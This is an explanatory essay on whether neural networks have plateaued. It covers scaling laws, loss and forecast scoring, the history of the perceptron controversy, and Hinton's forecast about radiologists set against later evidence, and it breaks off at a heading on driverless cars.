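# Have neural networks reached a plateau, or will they transform the world? Past forecasts and the evidence to late 2026

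## What a plateau would mean, and how a forecast is judged

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result on to further units. The weights are the network's parameters, which a training procedure adjusts using examples. Deep learning is the training of networks that have many layers of units. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are deep networks that predict the next piece of a text. Developers then adapt them to answer questions and carry out tasks.

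Since 1958, people have forecast both that neural networks would soon do almost anything and that they had reached their limit. Both kinds of forecast have often failed. They are hard to judge because many give no date or probability, and because the word "plateau" has at least three meanings. Neural networks can reach a plateau in one sense but not in another.

### How a language model learns

A language model starts with random parameters. It takes in text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the partly trained model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.02. The error on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. For each parameter, calculus gives the rate at which the error would change if that parameter increased slightly. Together,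 these rates are the gradient. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats this with the next batch of text. If the model later gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the error on that token falls to about 0.5.

Pretraining is this procedure at enormous scale. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), modern models train on up to trillions of tokens and have from millions to more than a trillion parameters. Pretraining a large commercial model may take months. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the next token in the text.

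Pretraining produces a network that continues text, and post-training turns it into a useful assistant. Developers train the network further on a much smaller set of instructions with good answers, and then commonly apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answers. The model writes several answers to the same problem, the checker scores each as plus one or minus one, and training makes answers like the better ones more probable. Van Duijn and colleagues treat it as an open question whether pretraining or post-training matters more.

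A model's parameters stay fixed after training, but a developer can still vary how much compute (the number of arithmetic operations) the model uses to answer each question. This is called inference compute. A model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers uses more inference compute and may answer better. Developers can therefore put compute into pretraining, post-training or inference, and a slowdown in one does not necessarily mean a slowdown in the others.

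### Three meanings of "plateau"

Someone who says that neural networks have reached a plateau may mean that the best systems have stopped becoming more capable. They may instead mean that each gain takes more resources than the last, which economists call diminishing returns. Or they may mean that firms, households and public bodies get little more out of the systems than before, whatever the systems can do.

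A hypothetical program translates court documents, and we measure its capability by the longest document it can translate without an error. In one scenario, that length doubles every year, from one page to two, four and eight, while the cost of training rises from $1 million to $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Courts buy every version and clear more cases. Costs rise steeply, but neither the program's capability nor its effect on the courts has stalled.

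If the price of a doubling instead stayed at $1 million, and the owners stopped training at eight pages because of a lawsuit, capability would stop rising even though the next doubling would cost no more than the last. The program's effect would keep growing for years as courts that had ignored it began to use it.

The program might also improve every year at a steady price, but in a country where a sworn translator must read and sign every page. Translations would then leave the courthouse no sooner than before. A newspaper could report in each of these cases that AI translation had hit a plateau, but the remedy would be a cheaper training method in one, a settlement in another and a change in the law in a third.

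Scores can also level off because of a limit in the test. If the test contains no document longer than eight pages, scores can't rise above 100%, even if the program keeps getting better at longer documents. Researchers call this benchmark saturation, and it is easy to mistake for a halt in the program's improvement.

### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

Rising cost is the meaning for which researchers have a formula. It starts from the loss, which is the error described above averaged over many tokens of text, normally text that the network did not see in training:

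loss = −(1/T) × the sum of ln p over T tokens

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss is also called "log-perplexity". Lower is better for both. A loss of 3 means a perplexity of e³, or about 20, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. If text were completely predictable, a perfect model would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

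Losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes this point about the losses, all below 1, that OpenAI published for its models in November 2026. Those losses cannot be compared with the figures that follow, which come from other text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with this scaling law:

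L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. What people write next is never fully determined by what they wrote before, and E stands for that remaining uncertainty.
- A and a are fitted numbers that set how much loss comes from the network being too small, and how fast this part shrinks as N grows.
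- B and b do the same for having too little training text.

The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed computing budget, a larger model must be trained on less data. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar budget to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, and it did better than Gopher on a large range of tests.

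The part of the loss above E is the reducible loss, and the exponents determine how much more input it takes to reduce it. If there were a single input and the reducible loss fell as 1 divided by that input to the power 0.1, multiplying the input by k would divide the reducible loss by k^0.1. Halving it would require k^0.1 = 2, so k = 2^10 = 1,024. Halving it again would take another factor of 1,024, so reaching a quarter of the original reducible loss would take more than a million times the original input. Ten times the input would remove only about 21% of the reducible loss.

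The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues found are more favorable than that. Halving the size term takes about 7.7 times the parameters and halving the data term about 12 times the tokens, so halving both takes some 90 times the compute. Returns still diminish from the start, and there is no point on the curve at which a plateau begins. If a critic shows that the latest tenfold increase in compute reduced loss only slightly, the formula already implied that result.

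The effect also appears in very small systems. In *Is More Data Worth the Cost?*, Wiegand, Hrycej and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 2.4 million adjustable parameters on news articles. The network reached about 90% of its final accuracy with about 30% of the data.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer an explanation for why the data exponent is so small. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, so a network needs more text to detect longer-range links. Each increase in range also removes less uncertainty about the next token than the one before. They calculate the exponent from the rates of these two declines, without fitting it to the loss curve, and the result matched networks that they trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. If it also holds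 for far larger models, which they did not test, part of the growing need for text comes from language itself and not from poor engineering.

The law is a fit to past runs, and forecasters should not rely on it too heavily. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), it predicts large runs poorly from small ones, and its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens. The law also assumes that every training token is new. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with up to 16 passes over the same text. They found that each further pass did more damage than the last, until the loss rose. The damage appeared sooner in larger networks.

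### Why a smooth loss curve does not reveal abilities

We could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the last digit of a long multiplication, and a model goes from giving the right digit a probability of 0.1 to giving it 0.99. The model has learned something important, but its average loss has dropped by only about 0.0002.

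The way a test is scored can also make steady progress look like a sudden leap. If a calculation has ten steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time (with independent errors) finishes fewer than 1% of calculations correctly. At 80% per step it finishes 11%, and at 95% it finishes 60%. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes a test of 204 tasks compiled by 450 researchers. On most tasks larger models did predictably better, but on some the score stayed near zero and then jumped.

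Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or a product of the scoring. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes the objection that a measure with partial credit would show smooth improvement, but he does not think it explains the jumps away. The dispute matters less for forecasting than one might expect. A person who needs a correct sum cannot use a wrong answer with nine correct steps, and a smoother measure helps forecasters anticipate a jump only if somebody thought to track it beforehand. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post published with the company's loss figures, concedes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

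Pretraining loss is good evidence about pretraining but weak evidence about whether capability as a whole has stopped improving, for two further reasons. First, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more accurate model can have worse perplexity if its confidence has risen faster than its accuracy. Second, post-training can change what a model does without changing its pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared three successive versions of the company's Claude Sonnet model whose pretraining losses hardly differed. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* in December 2026.

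### Scoring a forecast

A checkable forecast has a claim, a date, a probability and a resolution rule, which fixes in advance what evidence will settle the question and who will decide. "Machines will soon translate as well as people" has only a vague claim. A forecaster could instead give an 80% probability that a program will match a professional translator in a test held by 31 December 2028. Three professional translators would compare the program's English versions of 100 unpublished Finnish articles with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and the forecast would be correct if they rated the program's at least as good in 50 or more cases.

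Even this leaves open whether the program may consult a dictionary, whether it may translate each article twenty times and submit the best attempt, and what happens if nobody runs the test. A forecaster who doesn't settle these points can claim success either way.

The usual measure for yes/no questions is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Its simple form is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The 80% forecast that the translation program will pass scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, and a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 1.

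Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who correctly believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming certainty. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Many forecasts are needed to check whether the events a forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

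Older forecasts about neural networks rarely included a probability, so most cannot be scored by squared error. We can still ask whether the claim came true by its date, which assumption failed if it did not, and which kind of plateau the forecaster meant. The kind of plateau matters because a prediction that deep learning will "hit a wall" can be right about cost but wrong about capability.

### The main positions

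People disagree about different kinds of plateau, so some of the following views are compatible. In late 2024, headlines declared that scaling was dead because larger pretraining runs no longer justified their cost. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that pretraining had only paused, because chips were scarce and developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models. Some people hold that post-training and inference compute can sustain progress whatever happens to pretraining. Some expect progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research that improves them. Others think that present kinds of neural network lack something essential to human intelligence that no amount of data or compute will supply. Still others consider the model the smaller part of the question, because its effect depends on the applications people build with it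 and on the software, firms and institutions around it.

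## The perceptron: predictions of success in 1958 and of failure in 1969

In July 1958 the US Navy and Frank Rosenblatt, a research psychologist it funded at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, presented to the press an early neural network that Rosenblatt called the perceptron. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, mathematicians at MIT, published a book of proofs about what perceptrons cannot do, in which they also guessed that networks with more layers would be no more fruitful. People still cite the 1958 publicity as a classic example of hype about neural networks, and the 1969 guess as one of dismissing them too early.

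### How a perceptron learns

Rosenblatt (1958) described the design in his laboratory's magazine. Light falls on a grid of sensors, the "retina". Each association unit, or A-unit, receives signals from sensors chosen at random. A response unit adds up the signals from the A-units and gives one of two answers, such as "square" or "circle". The wiring between the retina and the A-units is fixed, and learning changes only how strongly each A-unit's signal counts.

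In the 1958 version, an A-unit gained strength whenever it was active. The experimenter showed the machine a square and forced the answer "square", which made the active A-units on the "square" side gain strength faster than those on the "circle" side. A new square tends to switch on many of the same A-units as earlier squares, so the machine can often classify it correctly.

Rosenblatt later used a rule that changes the weights only after a mistake. The response unit has inputs x1, x2 and so on, each either 1 (on) or 0 (off), with weights w1, w2 and so on. It outputs 1 if

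w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … > θ

and otherwise 0, where θ is a number called the threshold. If the unit outputs 0 when the right answer is 1, we add each input to its weight and lower θ by 1. If it outputs 1 when the right answer is 0, we subtract each input from its weight and raise θ by 1.

Suppose a unit with two inputs should output 1 when at least one of them is on (the logical function OR). We start with both weights and the threshold at zero and go through the cases (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) repeatedly. After four corrections, the unit has w1 = 1, w2 = 1 and θ = 0 and gets every case right. The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that the rule will find correct weights after a finite number of corrections if such weights exist.

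### What Rosenblatt, the Navy and the newspapers claimed

No perceptron machine existed in July 1958, but Rosenblatt had simulated one on an IBM 704 computer and calculated how accurately a perceptron would tell squares from circles. With 100 A-units for each answer, and 100 squares and 100 circles as training examples, it should be right 92% of the time on shapes it had seen and 85% of the time on new ones. With unlimited training, both figures would settle at 88.7%. More A-units would bring accuracy closer to 100%. He reported that the simulations had confirmed the theory's main predictions.

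In a simpler demonstration for reporters, the computer learned to tell left from right after fifty attempts, according to the New York Times of 8 July. In a widely quoted sentence, the same article reported that the Navy had revealed the embryo of a computer that it expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Later accounts, such as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, present this as the newspaper's own description rather than the Navy's expectation.

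The Navy was more restrained in writing. The July entry on the perceptron in the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) did not mention walking, reproduction or consciousness, and said the pilot machine was about a year from completion. It did claim that Rosenblatt had "demonstrated and proven" the concept of a machine that recognizes its surroundings without human training, and that the simulated perceptron had taught itself each time. Rosenblatt's article does not support that. He wrote that the basic perceptron, left alone, drifts toward giving the same answer to everything. He had a theorem that a modified version, whose A-units lose strength over time, would sort its inputs into meaningful classes unaided, but the simulations of that version were still under way.

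Rosenblatt's own forecasts were bold but mostly undated. He wrote that the perceptron could, in principle, read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. His more distant forecasts included automatic translation of speech, machines that find and summarize scientific literature, automatic pilots, and a robot passenger that would describe new environments in space. He also wrote that "we cannot expect practical applications in the immediate future" and that the next stage might take two years or ten.

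Rosenblatt was less careful with reporters. According to the Times, he said it would be possible in principle to build brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line and were conscious of their existence. The paper's 13 July headline, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*), was close to what he had published himself. Rosenblatt (1962) compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained of a Tulsa headline about a Frankenstein monster. He also gave the lack of mathematical rigor in his early reports as one reason for other scientists' hostility.

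Neural networks now do most of what Rosenblatt foresaw in his article, including reading, recognizing speech, translating and summarizing. But he wrongly thought that his design was nearly enough, with only one layer that learned and what he called an "amazingly small number of units".

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The best-known limit concerns exclusive or (XOR), a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is on. For a single threshold unit to compute XOR, its weights and threshold would have to satisfy four conditions:

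- Input (0,0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Input (1,0) must give 1, so w1 > θ.
- Input (0,1) must give 1, so w2 > θ.
- Input (1,1) must give 0, so w1 + w2 ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. The first condition requires θ to be non-negative, so 2θ is at least θ, and therefore w1 + w2 > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights will work, however long we train the unit.

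Two hidden units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. The first, h1, switches on if x1 + x2 > 0.5, which means at least one input is on. The second, h2, switches on if x1 + x2 > 1.5, which means both are on. The output unit switches on if h1 − h2 > 0.5.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
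| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) defined a perceptron as a machine that takes a weighted vote among a fixed set of simple tests on a picture, and asked what it can compute if each test looks at only a small part of it. How much each A-unit must see as pictures get larger was a more serious question than XOR. XOR alone would not have troubled Rosenblatt much, because a perceptron with an A-unit that looks at both inputs can compute it.

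A perceptron can do some things that look hard, such as checking whether a figure is convex. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and the perceptron can check this with tests that look at only three points each. But if each test sees only a small patch, the perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. Minsky and Papert proved this with four long figures that differ only at their left and right ends. The first is in two pieces, so its vote must not exceed the threshold. Changing either end alone makes the figure connected, so each change must add enough to push the vote over the threshold. No test can see both ends, so changing both adds both amounts and puts the vote further above the threshold. But the figure is then in two pieces again, so the perceptron gets it wrong for the same reason that it cannot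 compute XOR.

The parity theorem extends XOR to any number of inputs. The task is to decide whether the number of black points in a picture is odd. The course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* state that a perceptron that computes parity on n points must have at least one test that examines all n. The Mark I, which Rosenblatt's team later built, had 400 light sensors, so it would have needed at least one A-unit connected to all of them to compute parity.

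A perceptron cannot compute parity, which means telling whether a picture has an odd or even number of black points, if each of its tests ignores at least one point. Changing a point that a test ignores pairs each odd picture with an even one, and the test gives the same result for both. Its average result is therefore the same over all odd pictures as over all even ones. If this is true of every test, the average weighted vote is also the same for odd and even pictures, whatever the weights. But to compute parity, the vote would have to be above the threshold for every odd picture and never above it for an even one, so the two averages would have to differ.

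Checking the parity of a photograph has no practical use, so the results about how much hardware and time a perceptron needs mattered more in practice. On a grid of 100 by 100 points (with opposite edges joined), a perceptron needs tests that each cover many hundreds of points to recognize whether a figure is connected. For some other tasks correct weights exist, but the largest is so much bigger than the smallest that no simple analog device could store them. Learning time can grow faster than exponentially with the size of the retina, so a guarantee that learning will eventually succeed may be of little use.

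Minsky and Papert also reported that perceptrons usually worked well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems got harder, and that making them larger usually didn't help much. Rosenblatt had said that accuracy would approach 100% as he added A-units. Both claims could be true, because Rosenblatt's was about squares and circles. Adding A-units helps when small parts of a picture are enough to get the answer, but no number of them helps if each receives too little of the picture for the task.

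### The conjecture about more layers

All these theorems concern machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. The blog post *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017) recounts a review by H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt. Block praised the book's mathematics but found its title seriously misleading, because Minsky and Papert had used the word "perceptron" for a restricted class of the machines that Rosenblatt's group studied. Rosenblatt's program had already looked at deeper networks. The report by Rosenblatt and Kesten (1963) includes a paper on learning in four-layer perceptrons.

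Minsky and Papert discussed machines with many layers near the end of the book, in a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, such as its learning theorem, would carry over to these machines. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They doubted that anyone would find a good way to train deeper networks, or an interesting theory of them. They did not claim that such networks were unable to compute XOR, and on the same pages they pointed out that one could build a universal computer entirely out of threshold units.

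In *Quote Origin*, Garson O'Toole (2026), who traces the origins of quotations, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. O'Toole is right that the judgment was wrong and that it mattered. But Minsky and Papert presented it as an intuition and invited others to test it, which is more than most forecasters of the period did.

### What overturned the conjecture

Training a network with hidden layers requires working out how much each hidden weight contributed to a mistake. A threshold unit makes this difficult because its output jumps from 0 to 1. A small change to a hidden weight usually doesn't change the output, so there is no gradient to follow.

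Backpropagation gets around this by replacing the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve. It then works backward from the output, using the chain rule of calculus. Suppose the output is 0.4 and should be 1, and we measure the error as half the squared difference, or 0.18. Consider a weight on an input that is on, leading to a hidden unit whose output is 0.5 and whose connection to the output unit has weight 2. The error changes with that hidden weight at a rate of

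(0.4 − 1) × 0.24 × 2 × 0.25 × 1 = −0.072

where 0.24 and 0.25 are the slopes of the S-curves at the output unit and the hidden unit, and the final 1 is the input. Raising the weight by 0.1 would therefore lower the error by about 0.007. The same calculation gives a rate for every weight in the network, and gradient descent can then adjust them all.

Several people had worked out versions of backpropagation earlier, but it became widely known in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that hidden units trained with it learn useful features on their own. Minsky and Papert had thought a powerful convergence theorem might make multilayer machines viable, but backpropagation came with no such theorem. It can stop at a poor set of weights, but researchers adopted it because it usually worked.

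At first it worked on few problems. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) includes a recollection by Peter Norvig, later Google's director of research, who tried neural networks as a graduate student at Berkeley in the early 1980s. He and his fellow students got a network to learn XOR and then something slightly harder. When they gave it a real problem, it ran overnight and through another day without reaching an answer, so they went back to other methods. Norvig thinks a modern computer would have needed about five seconds. According to Liu, the networks that researchers could train around 1985 had about 10,000 parameters and four layers, and interest declined a second time from about 1990 to 2010.

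Most of the doubt ended in 2012, after an annual contest to label photographs from a collection called ImageNet. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, now known as AlexNet, with eight layers of trained weights and 60 million parameters. They trained it with backpropagation on 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, using two graphics processors for five to six days. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and an error meant that none was right. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best competing entry. Backpropagation was by then decades old, but researchers in the 1980s had lacked the labeled photographs and the processors. Some smaller improvements in technique also helped.

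None of this contradicts the theorems, because a network with trained hidden layers falls outside Minsky and Papert's definition of a perceptron. A single layer of adjustable weights still has the limits they proved in 1969.

### Did the book cause the fall in funding?

The usual story is that the book killed neural network research for well over a decade. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) called this the standard version and retold it as a fairy tale. Two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, compete for the favor of "Lord DARPA", named after the Pentagon's research agency. The artificial sister is jealous, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to kill her rival. The artificial sister stands for symbolic AI, the dominant approach of the 1970s, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

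The dates do not fit this story well, because Liu places the start of the decline around 1965, four years before the book was published. The Stanford Research Institute's group turned to symbolic AI, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford turned to single units used as adjustable signal filters. Rosenblatt's group ran short of money, and he died in a boating accident in 1971. Minsky and Papert may still have contributed to the decline, since they had been working on their critique for years and called most of the writing on perceptrons "without scientific value".

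The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) treats the episode as a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later article, he argues that the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own funding and authority produced the official reading, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that the whole approach had to be abandoned. Researchers at the time did read the results differently. This account seems the most plausible. Minsky and Papert's book gave people who already preferred symbolic AI a respectable reason to stop funding neural networks, and it probably deepened a decline that had already begun.

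Léon Bottou, a machine learning researcher who wrote the foreword to the 2017 reissue, would rather ask what Minsky and Papert understood that neural network researchers had missed, and may still be missing. He thinks it is the wrong question to ask whether the book killed the research.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1970

By 1970 the theorems had been published, and so had Block's objection that they covered only a restricted class of machines. Minsky and Papert had conceded that networks of threshold units could in principle compute anything a computer can. A careful reader could therefore have seen that the open question was how to train deeper networks. Nobody had a practical general method. However, a Finnish student, Seppo Linnainmaa, described the central calculation of backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis, without applying it to neural networks.

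Cost was the other obstacle. Rosenblatt had written that the price of an A-unit would have to fall to a few hundredths of its 1958 level. Minsky recalled in a 1981 interview, quoted by Liu, that he gave up on random networks partly because they might need "thousands or millions of neurons" that he could not afford. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that engineers of the period could have built special hardware for backpropagation, but only at great expense. Critics of deep learning were still comparing its limits with those Rosenblatt faced in 2021.

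Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer of 1970, managed about 10 million a second in practice, so the training would have taken it around 1,600 years. Researchers who knew about backpropagation therefore still could not have trained AlexNet in the 1970s. But Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, had pointed out in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. A forecaster who took that seriously had good reason to think that computers would eventually be fast enough.

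Someone in 1970 might reasonably have put a 90% chance on no multilayer neural network reading checks for banks by 1980. That forecast would have been correct, with a Brier score of 0.01. The same forecast for 2000 would have scored 0.81, because by the late 1990s American banks were reading checks with multilayer networks developed by Yann LeCun and his colleagues. The theorems did not support the longer forecast, since they did not cover these networks.

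## Radiologists and driverless cars: forecasts of jobs replaced

AlexNet's success in 2012 led people to ask which jobs consist mainly of looking at something and deciding what to do. Reading medical scans and driving were two obvious answers, and within a few years there were prominent forecasts that both jobs would disappear. Radiologists now earn more than they did when Geoffrey Hinton forecast that deep learning would outdo them, and American employers struggle to find enough of them. Driverless taxis exist, but they arrived years later than car makers had predicted and still carry only a small share of passengers.

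### Hinton's forecast of 2016

Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, made his forecast at a 2016 conference on machine learning and business. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff without noticing. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that "it might be ten years". The podcast Data Skeptic quotes this hedge, but many retellings leave it out. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton were on stage with Hinton and that nobody objected.

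Gans separates the prediction from the advice, which needed much stronger evidence. An American doctor who began training in radiology in 2016 would have finished in about 2021 and might work into the 2050s. Turning that doctor away would be justified only if hospitals stopped needing radiologists, which would take more than a program that read scans better than they did.

Hinton's forecast was partly right about accuracy, and that part came true early. Mousa recounts in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published in the magazine Works in Progress, that a network called CheXNet, released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmark tests for hundreds of diseases. But no single program in her account matches a radiologist across everything a hospital scans. If we read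 "completely obvious" as a probability of 95%, the forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0025 when judged on single findings in a test, and a terrible one of 0.90 when judged on the radiologist's whole range of work.

Hospitals have adopted AI tools, though mostly to assist radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three quarters of all medical AI devices. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists use AI. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun trying or deploying it reported a high degree of success. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, radiologists use AI to decide which scans to read first, sharpen images and help summarize reports.

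The forecast failed most clearly on demand for radiologists. American training programs offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Average pay was $520,000, which Mousa puts at over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over that decade, so the real gain was closer to 9%. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

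Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He now expects AI and radiologists together to do most of the image interpretation. This forecast is reasonable, but it differs from his earlier one because radiologists would still have jobs and need training.

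The ten years that Hinton allowed as a hedge have now passed too. A commenter on the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* had restated the forecast as a checkable claim that, by November 2026, deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, setting aside any rule that requires a trained physician. Such rules are one of several reasons why radiologists are still employed.

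### Why accurate tools did not remove the job

Most radiology models detect one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a CT scan of the lungs. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans American hospitals perform. Developers have built few tools for the spine or the thyroid, partly because training a model requires many labeled examples. Ultrasound tools are even harder to build, because operators take the images from many angles.

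A model's accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply its training data. The hospital may use different scanners, and its staff may record results differently. Developers usually train on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis, which doctors also find easiest. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the image. Of the models in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital.

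Such a drop can multiply the false alarms, each of which a radiologist has to check. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients have a disease, and a model detects 90% of them and correctly clears 95% of the healthy patients. It finds 18 cases and raises 49 false alarms. If it clears only 80% of healthy patients at the next hospital, it still finds 18 cases but raises 196 false alarms.

Doctors also behave differently when a machine is helping them. American clinics began using computer-aided detection for mammograms after the FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2010 clinicians read about 74% of the country's mammograms with it. The software had done well in trials, but researchers who analyzed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that had adopted it carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, breast specialists who saw the computer's prompts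 identified barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without prompts identified 68%. Many of the specialists with prompts seemed to take a missing prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

That software was far more primitive than today's, so we shouldn't judge current systems by it. In a Swedish trial called MASAI, Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which a neural network first scored each mammogram for risk and only the riskiest went to two readers. In results published in 2025, radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. But a radiologist still read every image, and most of the saving came from dropping the second reader, which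 American clinics normally don't have.

The obstacles to letting software read medical images without a doctor are mainly legal and financial. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show the FDA that the tool performs as well as those already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that it will reject any image it can't read reliably. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is allowed to work without a doctor, but only on adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the condition. If the photographs are poor, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. Many malpractice insurers cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. The company behind IDx-DR therefore agrees to pay for the program's errors if the clinic follows the label.

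Radiologists also do much besides interpreting images, which took up 36% of their time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If software interpreted all the images, and the other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, the same staff could handle about 1.56 times as many scans (1/0.64), so demand would have to rise by about 56% to keep them all busy.

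A rise of that size has happened before, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Within a year of the switch, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive on CT. The typical wait for an X-ray report on an emergency patient who had gone home fell from 76 hours to 38. Doctors responded by ordering more scans, and imaging per insured American patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Scanners were also improving, so the switch to digital images does not explain all of the increase. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs.

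A reader commenting on her article doubts that the 36% figure is typical, because many radiologists now work from home and do little but read scans. For a radiologist who spends 90% of the day reading, the same calculation gives ten times as many scans per person, and demand could not plausibly rise enough to match that. Approval rules and insurance protect these radiologists more than the variety of their work does, and the rules can change. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, already claims that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, which quotes him, argues that AI is not ready to do so at any meaningful scale, but neither side can cite a hospital system that has tried it.

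### Driverless cars by 2021

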